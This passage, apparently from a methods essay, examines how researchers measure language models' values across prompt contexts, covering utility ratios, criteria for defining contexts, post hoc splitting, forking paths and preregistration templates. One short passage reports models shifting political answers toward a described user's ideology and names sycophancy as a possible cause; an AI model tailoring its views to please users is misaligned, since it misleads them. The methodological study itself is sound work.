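An error of 0.2, which makes a typical measurement wrong by about a fifth, gives a ratio of 1.57, and an error of 0.4 gives 2.47. Trhlik and colleagues also report a typical ratio of 1.55 between any two contexts, which doesn't grow with the number of contexts but still includes the noise.

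Each outcome appeared in 980 choices per context, so the error is probably well below 0.4 for most outcomes. It can be much larger for outcomes close in value to "no change", which the researchers fixed at zero, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies any error. Fixing "no change" at zero also means that the ratio between two outcomes' utilities can change when only the value of the status quo has changed. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, their ratio is 2. If a Reddit prompt lowers only the value the model places on the status quo, by one unit, the utilities become 3 and 2 and the ratio falls to 1.5. The Reddit prompt did greatly lower the value Mistral placed on the status quo.

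These ratios also aren't exchange rates in Mazeika and colleagues' sense. A ratio of utilities gives an exchange rate only if utility is proportional to quantity, and their utility curves were logarithmic.

Context may well change how models trade one outcome against another, but the size of the effect is unknown. When Qwen had to answer without reasoning first, its median ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36, and an error of about 14 per cent in each rate could by itself produce a ratio of 1.36. Researchers could easily compute a baseline by drawing five random samples of answers from a single context, fitting the utilities to each sample and calculating the same ratio.

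### Is "neutral" a context?

Trhlik and colleagues argue that the neutral prompt is itself a context, and that earlier studies were wrong to treat it as a baseline. As evidence, they cite the lean towards the North and the reasoning the models wrote before choosing. Under the neutral prompt, this reasoning read like a formal essay and contained more hedging words such as "perhaps" than in any other context, and the verdict usually came only in the final third. In the utility experiment, the neutral prompt was the second most divergent context, after the Reddit post.

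They are right that leaving out the task doesn't reveal a preference unaffected by circumstances. A bare question still has a style, and a model may infer from that style that someone is testing it or expects a careful answer. Their further claim, that the neutral prompt is often an outlier, is weaker. The neutral prompt's wording closely resembled that of the news article. In a separate experiment, classifiers scored the emotions and personality traits in free text, and neutral and news were among the more typical contexts, while the vlog was the outlier. The neutral prompt is therefore a reasonable reference point for comparisons, as long as nobody treats its results as the model's real values.

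### The same kind of change, judged differently

Khan and colleagues made a similar-looking change and expected it to have no effect. In their hiring task, models compared two versions of a cover letter written in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. They varied the role assigned to the model in the opening line, which was hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. The researchers chose these roles because they "should not elicit different views" on the quality of a letter.

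The role affected three of the six cultural contrasts: individualism against collectivism, long-term against short-term outlook, and attitude to uncertainty. On those three, the standard deviation of the average ratings across roles was between 0.29 and 0.37. Across rating scales with four, five and six points, the equivalent standard deviation was at most 0.09. Khan and colleagues took this as evidence that the models lack stable cultural preferences.

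Both studies changed a line at the top of the prompt, kept the choice the same and found that the models' answers changed. Khan and colleagues treated the change as unreliability, while Trhlik and colleagues treated it as a preference that varies with context. Trhlik and colleagues would not regard the hiring roles as a deployment context, because they set aside prompts that tell a model whom to play, which they say are expected to change its answers. Yet their vlog prompt, which had the most distinctive effect on country rankings, is also the context closest to a role, because it requires the model to speak as the user who presents the video.

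Four criteria could settle such disagreements. The table applies them to changes from the two studies.

| Change | Same meaning? | Could justify a different preference? | Do users meet it? | Stable pattern of answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Yes | No | Mainly through software | Often |
| "Writing" becomes "composing" | Yes | No | Yes | No clear effect |
| Neutral prompt becomes vlog script | Same question, different task | Depends on what the model is choosing | Yes | Yes |
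| Hiring manager becomes job applicant | No | Arguably | Yes | Not tested |

### Sameness of meaning

Under this criterion, a change that preserves the meaning of a prompt is a change of format, and any other change creates a new context. The criterion works well for option order, answer labels and close synonyms. It also implies that Khan and colleagues used the term "non-semantic" too loosely for their variations, since a hiring manager and a job applicant are different people.

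It is hard to decide which words have to keep their meaning. "Which country has better vibes?" is the same question in a vlog and in a news article, but the prompts as a whole are requests for different things. Adding a "No preference" option keeps the question the same but changes the answers the model can give. Judging the whole prompt also produces unwanted contexts. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions after long records of software work to check that irrelevant material made no difference, yet the records changed the meaning of the prompt. So the criterion can identify many changes of format, but a difference in meaning isn't enough to establish a new context.

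### A difference that could justify a different preference

Decision theory has a similar problem. It usually requires preferences to be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after refusing the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome.

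If Maurice may split outcomes whenever he likes, he can never violate transitivity. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises attempts to rescue transitivity in this way and cites Broome's warning that they can leave it with no content. Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice might then be able to distinguish two outcomes because one involves cowardice, but not because they fall on different days of the week.

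Under this rule, a change of prompt would create a new context only if something in the prompt could give a reason for a different preference. *Alignment Revisited* contains a clear example. It first asks whether one may sacrifice one life to save five, then describes a self-driving car that can spare five pedestrians by swerving into one other person or, in another version, two. If a model swerves in only one version, the change of answer is not a sign of inconsistency, because the extra death is a possible reason for it. A request to write a vlog, however, would clearly not create a new context for a question about life expectancy, since writing a vlog gives no reason to think that people live longer in Saudi Arabia.

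The rule is harder to apply to the writing tasks. If the model is choosing between states of the world, the task is irrelevant, because a death averted in South Asia is the same event whoever writes about it. If it is choosing which case to argue in a text, the audience may be a good reason to choose differently. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell which kind of choice the model is making, and they leave open whether its preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects.

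Whether the hiring roles count as different contexts is also a matter of judgement. A career coach who helps organisations assess applicants should probably want the same letter as a hiring manager. But the prompt places the manager in an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which could be a reason to favour a letter with a long-term outlook. Role had its largest effect on the contrast between long-term and short-term outlook. A plainer description of the manager would have made a better test.

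People can also disagree about what counts as a reason. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a choice already contains everything relevant to the person choosing, and does not judge whether that description is legitimate. With Maurice, one could ask whether cowardice matters to him. But a study of a language model's values is trying to discover what matters to the model, so the researchers have to decide which reasons to allow. Still, Broome's rule makes them state a reason that others can dispute, which is much better than only declaring that two prompts differ.

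### A difference users meet in practice

Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks that people commonly give to language models. By this criterion, their contexts deserve attention because a model's preferences could affect what it writes for users. The hiring roles also meet the criterion, since managers, applicants and coaches can all ask a chatbot about a cover letter.

The criterion is most useful where the question itself doesn't change. ChatGPT has a memory that draws on a user's earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked their own accounts election questions just before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other models, not given the memory setting, rated how far each answer favoured the Democrats or the Republicans.

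An answer given with memory differed in slant from one given without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The effects are small, but the Algorithms+Elections Project subtracted the ordinary variation between repeated answers, a baseline that the exchange-rate figure lacks. The wording of the question stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference.

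However, practical relevance does little to settle whether two prompts belong to the same context. Users often make typing errors, but nobody proposes that a model has a separate set of values for misspelt questions. How finely to divide real use is also a matter of judgement, because a Reddit post could be its own context or part of a broader one for informal writing. A familiar task can also come in an unfamiliar prompt. For example, few people who want a Reddit post about two countries would forbid a tie and require the last line to contain only the winner's name.

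### A stable if–then profile

Personality psychologists faced a similar puzzle, because people behave much less consistently across situations than words like "aggressive" or "shy" suggest. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that some of this variation is itself part of personality. One child may become aggressive when other children tease them but not when an adult warns them, while another does the reverse. Children observed at a summer camp tended to repeat their own patterns. Mischel and Shoda described these patterns as if–then profiles: if the situation is A, the person does X, and if it is B, the person does Y.

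This criterion would count two groups of prompts as separate contexts for a model if the difference between them recurs. The vlog fits this criterion well. It was the least North-leaning context for Llama 3.3 70B after the rewording and at every temperature, and without reasoning its gap was still smaller than the neutral prompt's (2.38 places against 3.35). The case for separating neutral from news is weak, because rewording reversed their order. The hiring roles cannot yet be judged, because Khan and colleagues tried only one description of each.

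Unlike the other criteria, this one rests on measurement, but it can't distinguish a context from a persistent artefact. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" on yes/no questions. That pull is also a stable profile, but few people would call it a value. The situations in Mischel and Shoda's work meant something to the children, who had reasons to react differently to teasing and to a warning. A stable profile is therefore strongest as evidence when researchers have already chosen the contexts on other grounds, such as Broome's rule. If they can draw the groups freely after reading the answers, they can always find some division that fits.

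### The language of the question

The criteria conflict most when a researcher asks the same question in another language. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) contrast a model that behaves like a polyglot, who holds the same opinions in every language, with one that behaves like a multitude of monolingual speakers with different values. To avoid errors from machine translation, they used questions from the European Values Study that people had translated into eight languages. They varied the order of the answers, the labels and the last character of the prompt, which gave 5,760 versions of each question.

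The researchers tested more than 30 models and examined the seven most consistent ones in detail. On some questions, these seven gave answers that agreed across languages. On others, they gave answers specific to a language that persisted when the format changed. Llama 3.1 70B's answers to a question about paying to protect the environment were almost unanimous, whatever the language or format, but its answers on whether work should come before leisure were split almost evenly among agreement, disagreement and neutrality.

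A faithful translation keeps the meaning, so by that criterion language is a matter of format. Users also encounter differences in language constantly. Under Broome's rule, whether a change of language changes the context depends on the question. Asking in French is no reason to care less about the environment, but a question about giving a country's own citizens priority for jobs brings France to mind in French and Britain in English. A model might reasonably treat the two versions as questions about different labour markets.

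Comparing a model's answers in each language with those of people who speak it would provide further evidence. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compares one model's civic and moral judgements with data from the World Values Survey. If a model's answers differed between languages in the same way as the populations' answers, the differences would be unlikely to be a mere side effect of the wording. But that would not show which values the model holds, because it might be predicting what a typical speaker would answer.

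Labat and colleagues' results suggest that changing the language can change the context for one question and only the format for another. The same is true of the vlog, which changed Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of countries by vibes but did not change the gap between North and South on life expectancy. Anyone who claims that a model holds different values in different contexts therefore has to specify the questions as well as the contexts.

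## What splitting contexts after seeing the results does to a claim

Researchers often use *post hoc context splitting*, deciding which prompts belong together only after reading the answers. This can produce a claim about a model's values that fits the data perfectly but doesn't help predict what the model will do next.

### A claim that no answer could contradict

Suppose a model agrees with a proposition under some prompts and disagrees under others. If every prompt can count as its own context, a researcher can always say that the model holds one value where it agreed and another where it disagreed. That statement would fit any set of answers, including random ones. It also gives no basis for predicting the model's answer to the next prompt, which might belong to a new context.

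Ten yes-or-no prompts can produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) different patterns of answers. Suppose a researcher claims that a model gives one consistent answer in each of two contexts. If the researcher sorts the prompts into contexts after seeing the answers, all 1,024 patterns fit the claim, because every "yes" can go into context A and every "no" into context B. If the researcher sorts the prompts beforehand, only four patterns fit. If someone ranks the prompts by formality beforehand and the researcher later chooses only where "informal" ends and "formal" begins, 20 patterns fit.

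The same problem arises in arguments about rational agents. According to one line of reasoning, an agent that avoids self-defeating choices must act as if it were maximising a utility function, and some people have taken this to mean that advanced AI will pursue goals. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replies that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action, one can define

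U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Any behaviour by the agent then scores 1, even random twitching. The function is only a record of what the agent did, much as a list of one-prompt contexts is only a record of the answers.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has spent $150 to end up where it started, which looks irrational. But if an outcome is a complete history of the world, the agent may prefer histories in which it travels in a circle. Defining outcomes as states of the world at one moment doesn't solve the problem, because the agent comes back slightly older and with new memories, so the state isn't exactly the same.

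Ngo later doubted the essay's formal definitions but stood by its main argument that a charge of incoherence is meaningful only if someone groups outcomes by the features that people consider important. The equivalent for a language model is a rule that uses the prompts' features to sort them into a few contexts. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers must be able to apply this rule. Broome's rule about reasons could determine which features to use.

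A rule can also be too coarse. If it puts every prompt about a subject into one context, it would make sensible distinctions look like contradictions. A theory that looks only at momentary states has a similar problem. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The theory can't represent this reasonable goal, because no single moment would show whether the author had succeeded.

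One reply to Shah is that training tends to remove behaviour that wastes resources by going in circles, so a trained system is unlikely to value going in circles for its own sake. This evidence about training narrows the possible utility functions without relying on the behaviour in question. Claims about contexts could use similar evidence. For example, if a developer had trained a model to argue one side in opinion pieces, researchers would have a reason to treat opinion pieces as a separate context before reading any that the model wrote.

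### Ten prompts that are all the same

Sorting prompts into two groups by their results makes the groups appear to differ even when there is no real difference between them. This is more tempting than giving every prompt its own context, which few researchers would do.

Suppose that a researcher runs ten prompts 20 times each, and that the model has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing on every run of every prompt. The observed agreement rate for a single prompt then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

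√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112

or about 11 percentage points. Some prompts will produce 12 or 13 agreements and others seven or eight. The researcher puts the five highest-scoring prompts in context A and the five lowest in context B. Among ten random draws from a bell curve, the average of the top five exceeds the average of the bottom five by 1.48 standard deviations. The expected gap is therefore about 17 points, or roughly 58 per cent agreement in A and 42 per cent in B.

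A standard test would compare the 100 runs in A with the 100 runs in B. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 100), or 0.071, which gives a *z* of about 2.3. By convention, a result is significant if *z* exceeds 1.96, which should happen by chance one time in 20. When researchers split the prompts this way, about three quarters of studies would find a significant difference, even though the model behaves the same way on all ten prompts.

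The test fails because it assumes that the researcher chose the groups without regard to the answers. There are 126 ways to divide ten prompts into two groups of five, and sorting by score selects the one with the largest gap, which always puts the five highest-scoring prompts in the same group. If the researcher had chosen the groups beforehand, the chance of that would be only one in 126.

A researcher would probably read through the high-scoring prompts and look for something they share. With ten short texts, there is nearly always something. The high-scoring prompts may be longer or more polite, or they may mention a reader. Describing the split by that shared feature makes it look like a discovery about the model, even though the researcher chose the feature to fit the scores.

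### When the prompts really differ

Real prompts do have different effects, which makes the problem harder to detect. Suppose the true agreement rates of the ten prompts vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points. Random sampling raises the standard deviation of the observed rates to 18.4 points, and sorting the prompts by these rates produces an expected gap of about 27 points.

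If the researcher runs the same ten prompts again, the part of the gap that came from chance variation between runs disappears. Real differences between the prompts make up 66 per cent of the observed variance (15²/18.4²), so the expected gap shrinks to 66 per cent of 27, or about 18 points. If the researcher instead writes new prompts that fit the two descriptions, and the descriptions are unrelated to the model's answers, the expected gap is zero.

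| True standard deviation between prompts | Runs per prompt | Gap after sorting | Gap when the same prompts are rerun | Gap on new prompts if the label has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 17 points | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points | 20 | 22 points | 10 points | 0 |
| 15 points | 20 | 27 points | 18 points | 0 |
| 15 points | 1,000 | 22 points | 22 points | 0 |

Rerunning the same prompts shows that they have different effects, but they would have those effects whatever the researcher called them, so it doesn't test the label. Suppose the researcher labels the high-scoring group "formal", but it scores high because two of its prompts contain the word "surely", which encourages agreement. The group will score higher in every rerun even though the label is wrong. With 1,000 runs per prompt, the gap hardly changes between reruns, and the standard test gives a *z* of more than 20.

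The relevant sample size for a claim about a class of prompts is the number of prompts. In this example, the gap between two random groups of five prompts has a standard deviation of 11.6 points, but the test on individual runs uses 7.1. A meaningless label would therefore pass the test about 23 per cent of the time, even if the researcher had chosen it in advance. A researcher who tried five unrelated labels would have about a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed.

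### One test, many possible tests

The same concern applies to a researcher who has tried only one division of the prompts, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They write the result of a test as T(y; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for the choices made in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. In a preregistered study, φ is fixed before the data arrive. Someone who goes "fishing" tries many versions of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think a third situation, T(y; φ(y)), is much more common, in which the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

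The chance of a false positive depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. In the ten-prompt example, φ is the division into contexts. A different set of lucky runs would have led to a different division and a different description, and the researcher would still have run only one test.

Gelman and Loken illustrate this with an imaginary study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test when the questions concern either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that context matters. If the effect appears only in men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological. If it appears only in women, the researcher can say that women are more sensitive to context. The same could easily happen with a language model. If it leans further left in news articles than in essays, a researcher might say that it imitates journalists, and if it leans further right,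 that it is trying to seem balanced.

They also discuss a study which reported that ovulation made single women more liberal and married women more conservative. They point out that the opposite pattern could have been explained just as well. A context-indexed claim that a model favours one side in context A and the other in context B has the same structure. Researchers can make such a claim even if the model shows no preference on average, so they can keep searching for an effect after an overall result of zero.

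Language models make it easier to split contexts after seeing the results, because another version of an experiment takes seconds to run and costs pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro notes that a researcher could select three models that all showed anchoring and present their agreement as evidence that the result was robust.

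Gelman and Loken accept that forking paths matter much less when the real differences are large and the measurements precise. A researcher can measure a language model's response to each prompt precisely by repeating the prompt thousands of times, but this does little to support a claim about a whole class of prompts, because it adds no new prompts.

### Star signs in a heart trial

Medicine has a well-known example of splitting results after the fact. The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. In the first five weeks, 804 people in the aspirin group and 1,016 in the placebo group died of vascular causes. *The Lancet* asked for a table of results for different kinds of patient. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the researchers agreed on condition that the first line of the table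 compared patients by star sign.

The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (EBCTCG), which combines the results of cancer trials, uses a split of patients by star sign to warn about chance. Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, 150 died on aspirin and 147 on placebo. The other ten signs account for the remaining 654 deaths on aspirin and 869 on placebo. Allowing for the number of patients in each group, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9 per cent for Gemini and Libra and to lower them by 28 per cent for the other signs.

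If someone had named Gemini and Libra in advance, the probability of a difference this large would have been about 0.002. But there are 66 pairs of star signs, so the chance of at least one pair standing out this much could be as high as one in eight. It would be higher still if the researchers could also have picked out one sign or three. ISIS-1, an earlier trial of atenolol, a drug that slows the heart, shows how arbitrary such results are. When the EBCTCG counted deaths on the day of treatment and the day after, the drug worked best for Leos, with a 71 per cent reduction in deaths compared with an average of 24 per cent for the other signs. When it counted deaths over the first week, only Scorpios benefited significantly.

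Most readers will ignore the star-sign result because they don't believe that star signs change the effect of aspirin. Plausible labels are more likely to mislead them. In ISIS-2, aspirin also appeared not to help people with diabetes or people with a previous heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the astrological one. The investigators considered the result for previous heart attacks implausible because aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks in the same patients. Like a previous heart attack, "formal writing" sounds like a possible cause, so readers are less likely to ask how many other labels would have sounded equally good.

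### Hidden moderators

Psychologists had a similar argument after the 2015 project in which most repeated studies did not produce significant results. The effects in the repeats were about half as large as in the originals, Vaccaro notes. Some of the original researchers replied that their effects were real but depended on a condition that had changed, such as the country, the year or the kind of student taking part. Such a condition is called a *hidden moderator*.

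A difference in context may explain a particular failed replication, since people do behave differently in different places. But researchers can offer that explanation after every failure. If each failure adds another condition to the original finding, the finding eventually applies only to one group of students in one laboratory, which is much less than most of the original papers claimed.

Jay Van Bavel and colleagues tested the idea in 2016. They had raters judge how strongly the topic of each study should depend on time, place and culture, without telling them which studies had been successfully repeated. Studies of the more context-dependent topics had failed more often. Critics replied that the ratings mainly separated social psychology from cognitive psychology, which differ in many other ways. That is a serious objection, but the ratings could have turned out to be unrelated to the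 failures. Explanations invented separately for each failed study would have fit the failures whatever they were.

A researcher whose finding about a language model disappears when another team rewords the prompt can offer the same defence, that the new wording created a new context. This is easier to check with a language model. Psychologists can't bring back the students of 1998, but anyone who has the original model and prompts can reproduce the first result and then change one feature at a time. If the answers change with one particular feature, the researcher can test that feature as a moderator on other prompts. If they change a little with every feature, the proposed context is probably just a description of the original prompt.

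### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, show how hard it can be to classify a grouping as post hoc. In their study, models made choices with no right answer, between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. An AI model wrote 50 paraphrases of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?", and the study used each one for 200 pairs of items in both orders.

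Wording affected most of the models, though sometimes only slightly. The published variances imply a standard deviation across paraphrases of about 3 to 10 points, depending on the model and the type of item. For Gemini 3 Flash, the differences on numbers and names were small enough to be due to chance. Prompts that set different tasks may well differ more than paraphrases do, but even a standard deviation of 10 points would be enough to leave a gap of about 10 points when the ten sorted prompts in the earlier example were rerun.

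Blumer and colleagues then grouped the 50 prompts by grammar and by the meaning of their main words. Commands such as "Please indicate" seemed to favour the first option, while questions with a phrase inserted in the middle seemed to favour the second. Prompts with "decisive" or "judgmental" words appeared to produce stronger preferences than prompts with "aesthetic" or "psychological" ones.

Gemini created the categories and assigned the prompts to them using only the list of prompts, so it could not have fitted the groups to the answers. This rules out the simplest form of the problem of the 126 splits.

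The researchers still had some choice in what to compare. Gemini's labels covered grammar, meaning and tone, and the researchers plotted the results for grammar and meaning. Those two schemes have ten categories in total, which gives 21 pairs of categories from the same scheme. The researchers plotted two preferences, for the option shown first and for the option that comes first in alphabetical or numerical order, so there were 42 possible comparisons. About two of them would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

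Some of the groups are also small. Only three of the 50 prompts are commands, and the researchers had already picked out one of these, "Please identify your preferred option", as an unexplained outlier. The "decisive" group has 16 prompts, including the most extreme outlier in the study, which asks which item the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the item that came first in alphabetical or numerical order. That prompt alone could raise the group's average by about three points.

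Blumer and colleagues were more careful about chance elsewhere in the study. They corrected their tests of individual features for 183 comparisons. When they found that Gemini favoured certain themes among the cities, such as mythology, they compared the result with ten random assignments of cities to themes. They made no similar comparison when they plotted the average for each group of prompts. They also found that prompts which favoured the first name shown tended to favour the first city shown. This is good evidence that individual prompts have lasting effects, but, like a rerun, it doesn't show that grammar or meaning causes them.

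Readers should treat the grouping as exploratory, because nobody had predicted that commands would favour the first option, and three prompts are too few to establish it. The study doesn't use that label, but its wording is tentative ("seem to", "may"), and Blumer and colleagues say they have no complete classification of these effects.

### Contexts found by looking

Some contexts that researchers notice in the data are worth keeping. For example, the effect of asking which item to "put first" was probably discovered by looking at the results, but the explanation is obvious in hindsight, and the same thing happened with names, cities and numbers. The explanation also predicts that "Which would you list first?" should have a similar effect.

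ISIS-2 also tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and found the largest benefit in patients treated within four hours of the start of their pain. When the investigators pooled six trials, the drug reduced the odds of death by 31 per cent in patients treated within three hours and by 14 per cent in those treated after six hours. Patients can be divided by delay just as they can by star sign, but the pattern for delay appeared across trials and makes sense for a drug that restores blood flow.

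Gelman and Loken say they have often thought of such interactions only after looking at their own data. They object to treating the resulting significance test as if the researcher had planned it.

Philosophers of science discuss this as the difference between *prediction*, in which a theory correctly forecasts data that were not used to build it, and *accommodation*, in which someone builds the theory to fit the data. Prediction is often thought to be better evidence. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the method does not guard against overfitting, which is fitting a theory so closely to the accidents of one data set that it does worse on the next. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, goes further and argues that accommodation can have an advantage of its own.

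Hitchcock and Sober's condition seems right but demanding. One common safeguard, the Akaike information criterion, measures fit by the logarithm of the probability that a theory gives to the data and subtracts one unit for each adjustable number in the theory. In the example of ten identical prompts, replacing one agreement rate with two improves the fit by about three units and adds only one number, so the criterion wrongly gives two contexts the higher score. It doesn't include a penalty for choosing among 126 divisions. If all the divisions were equally plausible beforehand, that penalty should be another 4.8 units (the natural logarithm of 126), which gives the single rate the higher score.

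Even this correction can fail. When the prompts truly differ by 15 points, the two-context theory improves the fit by about eight units, which is more than the total penalty of 5.8. Both the single-rate theory and the two-context theory are false in this case. The researcher would also need to compare the two-context theory with the possibility that each prompt has its own rate. Without that comparison, penalising complexity would not protect against overfitting, however heavy the penalty.

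The timing of the data matters less than how the researcher used them. Dellsén notes that early writers often distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the theory or the data came first. Under a definition based on how the data were used, answers collected last year can still test a claim made today if they did not influence it. This is useful for work on language models because many teams publish large collections of answers that other researchers have never examined.

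The vlog prompt in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment is a fairly strong example of a context that stood out only once the results were in. They chose the five writing tasks before they saw the answers, so there were only 15 ways to divide the tasks into two groups. The vlog's pull towards the South then survived rewording and appeared in the other four models, and either check could have failed. The repeats at different temperatures add less, because they used the same prompts. The study had only one task of this kind, so it is still unclear what the context is. The preference could belong to video scripts, to informal speech or to any text in which the model speaks as the user.

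## When contexts should be fixed in advance, and what to write down

Whether a researcher needs to fix contexts in advance depends on the claim. The table sets out four kinds of claim. It combines Vaccaro's case for preregistering experiments on AI models with the problems that arise when researchers sort prompts by the models' answers, and it is not an established standard.

| Claim | What to fix before collecting data | How far the claim extends |
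|---|---|---|
| The model holds a value across formats | A list of variations that should not matter, and how large a shift counts as a change | The kinds of variation on the list |
| The model holds different values in different contexts | A rule for sorting prompts into contexts, and the direction of the difference | New prompts that fit the rule |
| The model's answers vary in certain ways | Nothing, as long as the researcher labels the work exploratory | The prompts tested, plus ideas for later tests |
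| The model gives a certain answer to one product's prompt | The prompt and the scoring, but no contexts | That prompt and that version of the model |

### Four kinds of claim

A claim that a value holds across formats can be disproved only if the researcher lists beforehand which variations count. Otherwise, when a format changes the answer, the researcher can call it a new context and leave it out. Readers can also see from the list what the claim does not cover, such as the neutral option that Mazeika and colleagues left out and Khan and colleagues tested.

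The researcher should also decide how large a shift would count as a change, such as 10 percentage points. A study with too few prompts will often find no significant differences even if the model's answers vary widely, so finding none isn't enough to show that the answers are stable.

A claim that values differ between contexts needs a rule for sorting prompts and a predicted direction, since a researcher can easily explain either direction after seeing the results. *Framing the Narrative* includes a preregistered test that has both. The researchers put a short description of the user before questions from national election surveys, and predicted that a model's answers would move towards that user's politics. Anyone can sort these prompts, because each description gives the user's ideology. Compared with neutral descriptions, liberal ones moved the answers of eight models by 0.46 to 0.90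 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale, and conservative ones moved them by 0.16 to 0.63 points in the conservative direction.

The prediction held for all eight models, though it could have failed for any of them. This is strong evidence that the two groups of prompts get different answers, but weaker evidence that the models hold different values for different users, since sycophancy would produce the same result.

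Researchers who only want to map how answers vary don't need to fix their contexts in advance, but they do need to label the work exploratory. Röttger and colleagues, for example, didn't need a theory of how blog posts affect answers to show that Mistral's answers changed in them. Much of what is known about format effects comes from exploratory work.

The narrowest claim concerns a single prompt. For example, a company may want to know what its customer-service assistant tells people about a strike at the company. It can run its own prompt a few hundred times and count the answers without defining any contexts. The result applies to that prompt and that model, and possibly only to that week, since GPT-4o's answers to Himmelreich's trolley prompt changed within nine days.

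### After the pilot and before the data

The best time to register is after the pilot and before collecting the confirmatory data. Registering earlier risks committing to prompts that don't work. In *Framing the Narrative*, almost all of Falcon 3 10B's replies to the prompts with user descriptions were blank. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41 per cent of these prompts still had no usable rating after reruns. The researchers left both models out of that analysis. A short pilot might have revealed the problem.

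A pilot can test a prompt format without favouring a particular result. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had models rate the motives of a Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is committing fraud. They first checked that a model would agree that Dr Bauer is a physician and disagree that Dr Bauer is a fish. They also tried versions of the story that stated a hostile or a protective motive outright, and kept the prompt style that separated the two most clearly. Their main question was how models rate motives that the story leaves open, and choosing a style this way does not obviously favour either answer.

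A researcher who tries several wordings may keep whichever one shows the effect. Vaccaro's example is someone who tries 15 versions of a prompt before registering one. If there is no effect, 15 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. Collecting new data will reveal whether the result was a sampling fluke, but not whether the wording happens to push the model towards the predicted answer. The researcher should therefore report the pilot in the registration and keep the pilot prompts out of the confirmatory set.

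Vaccaro also allows a staged registration, in which the researcher writes down how the pilot will change the design. For example, if accuracy on a task is above 90 per cent in the pilot, the researcher switches to harder questions from a backup set. A study of values could use a similar rule. If a model takes the same side in more than 90 per cent of pilot runs in both contexts, any gap between the contexts must be small, so the researcher moves to the next proposition on a list.

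### The fields of the template

In the first entry of Vaccaro's template, the researcher records the model's exact version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", along with the temperature, length limit, number of retries and dates of access. For a model that anyone can download, the researcher also records the exact file and any rounding of its parameters to save memory.

Himmelreich recommends also recording the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the server set-up. Researchers can't know this code in advance, but they can commit to logging it and decide beforehand what to do if it changes during the study.

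The next field holds the full text of every prompt, including any hidden instructions and worked examples. A summary such as "we asked for the model's opinion" isn't enough, because changing a single verb can shift the answers.

The researcher then reports the pilot history, including how many wordings and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Readers need this history to judge how surprising the final result is. Vaccaro doesn't treat a long history as misconduct.

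The researcher then names the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support. If another model will score free text, the template also includes that model's version, its instructions and a plan for handling disagreements between judges. The choice of judge can matter a great deal, as it did for the free-text answers in *Framing the Narrative*.

Refusals need their own rule, because a researcher can exclude them, ask again, fill in a value or count them as a separate category. In Himmelreich's second session, excluding replies without a verdict would have roughly tripled GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers.

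For a study of robustness, the template requires a complete list of the variants, a promise to report them all, and a rule for combining their results. Suppose the gap between two contexts is 20, 18, 15, 12 and −5 points in five formats. The claim passes if the rule uses the average gap, which is 12 points, or the direction of most gaps, since four of the five go the predicted way. It fails if the rule uses the worst case. All three rules are defensible, so the researcher should pick one before seeing the results.

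In the last fields, the researcher says what they will share and signs a statement that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro encourages people who use commercial models to keep every input and output, because the company may change the model later.

### A rule that a stranger can apply

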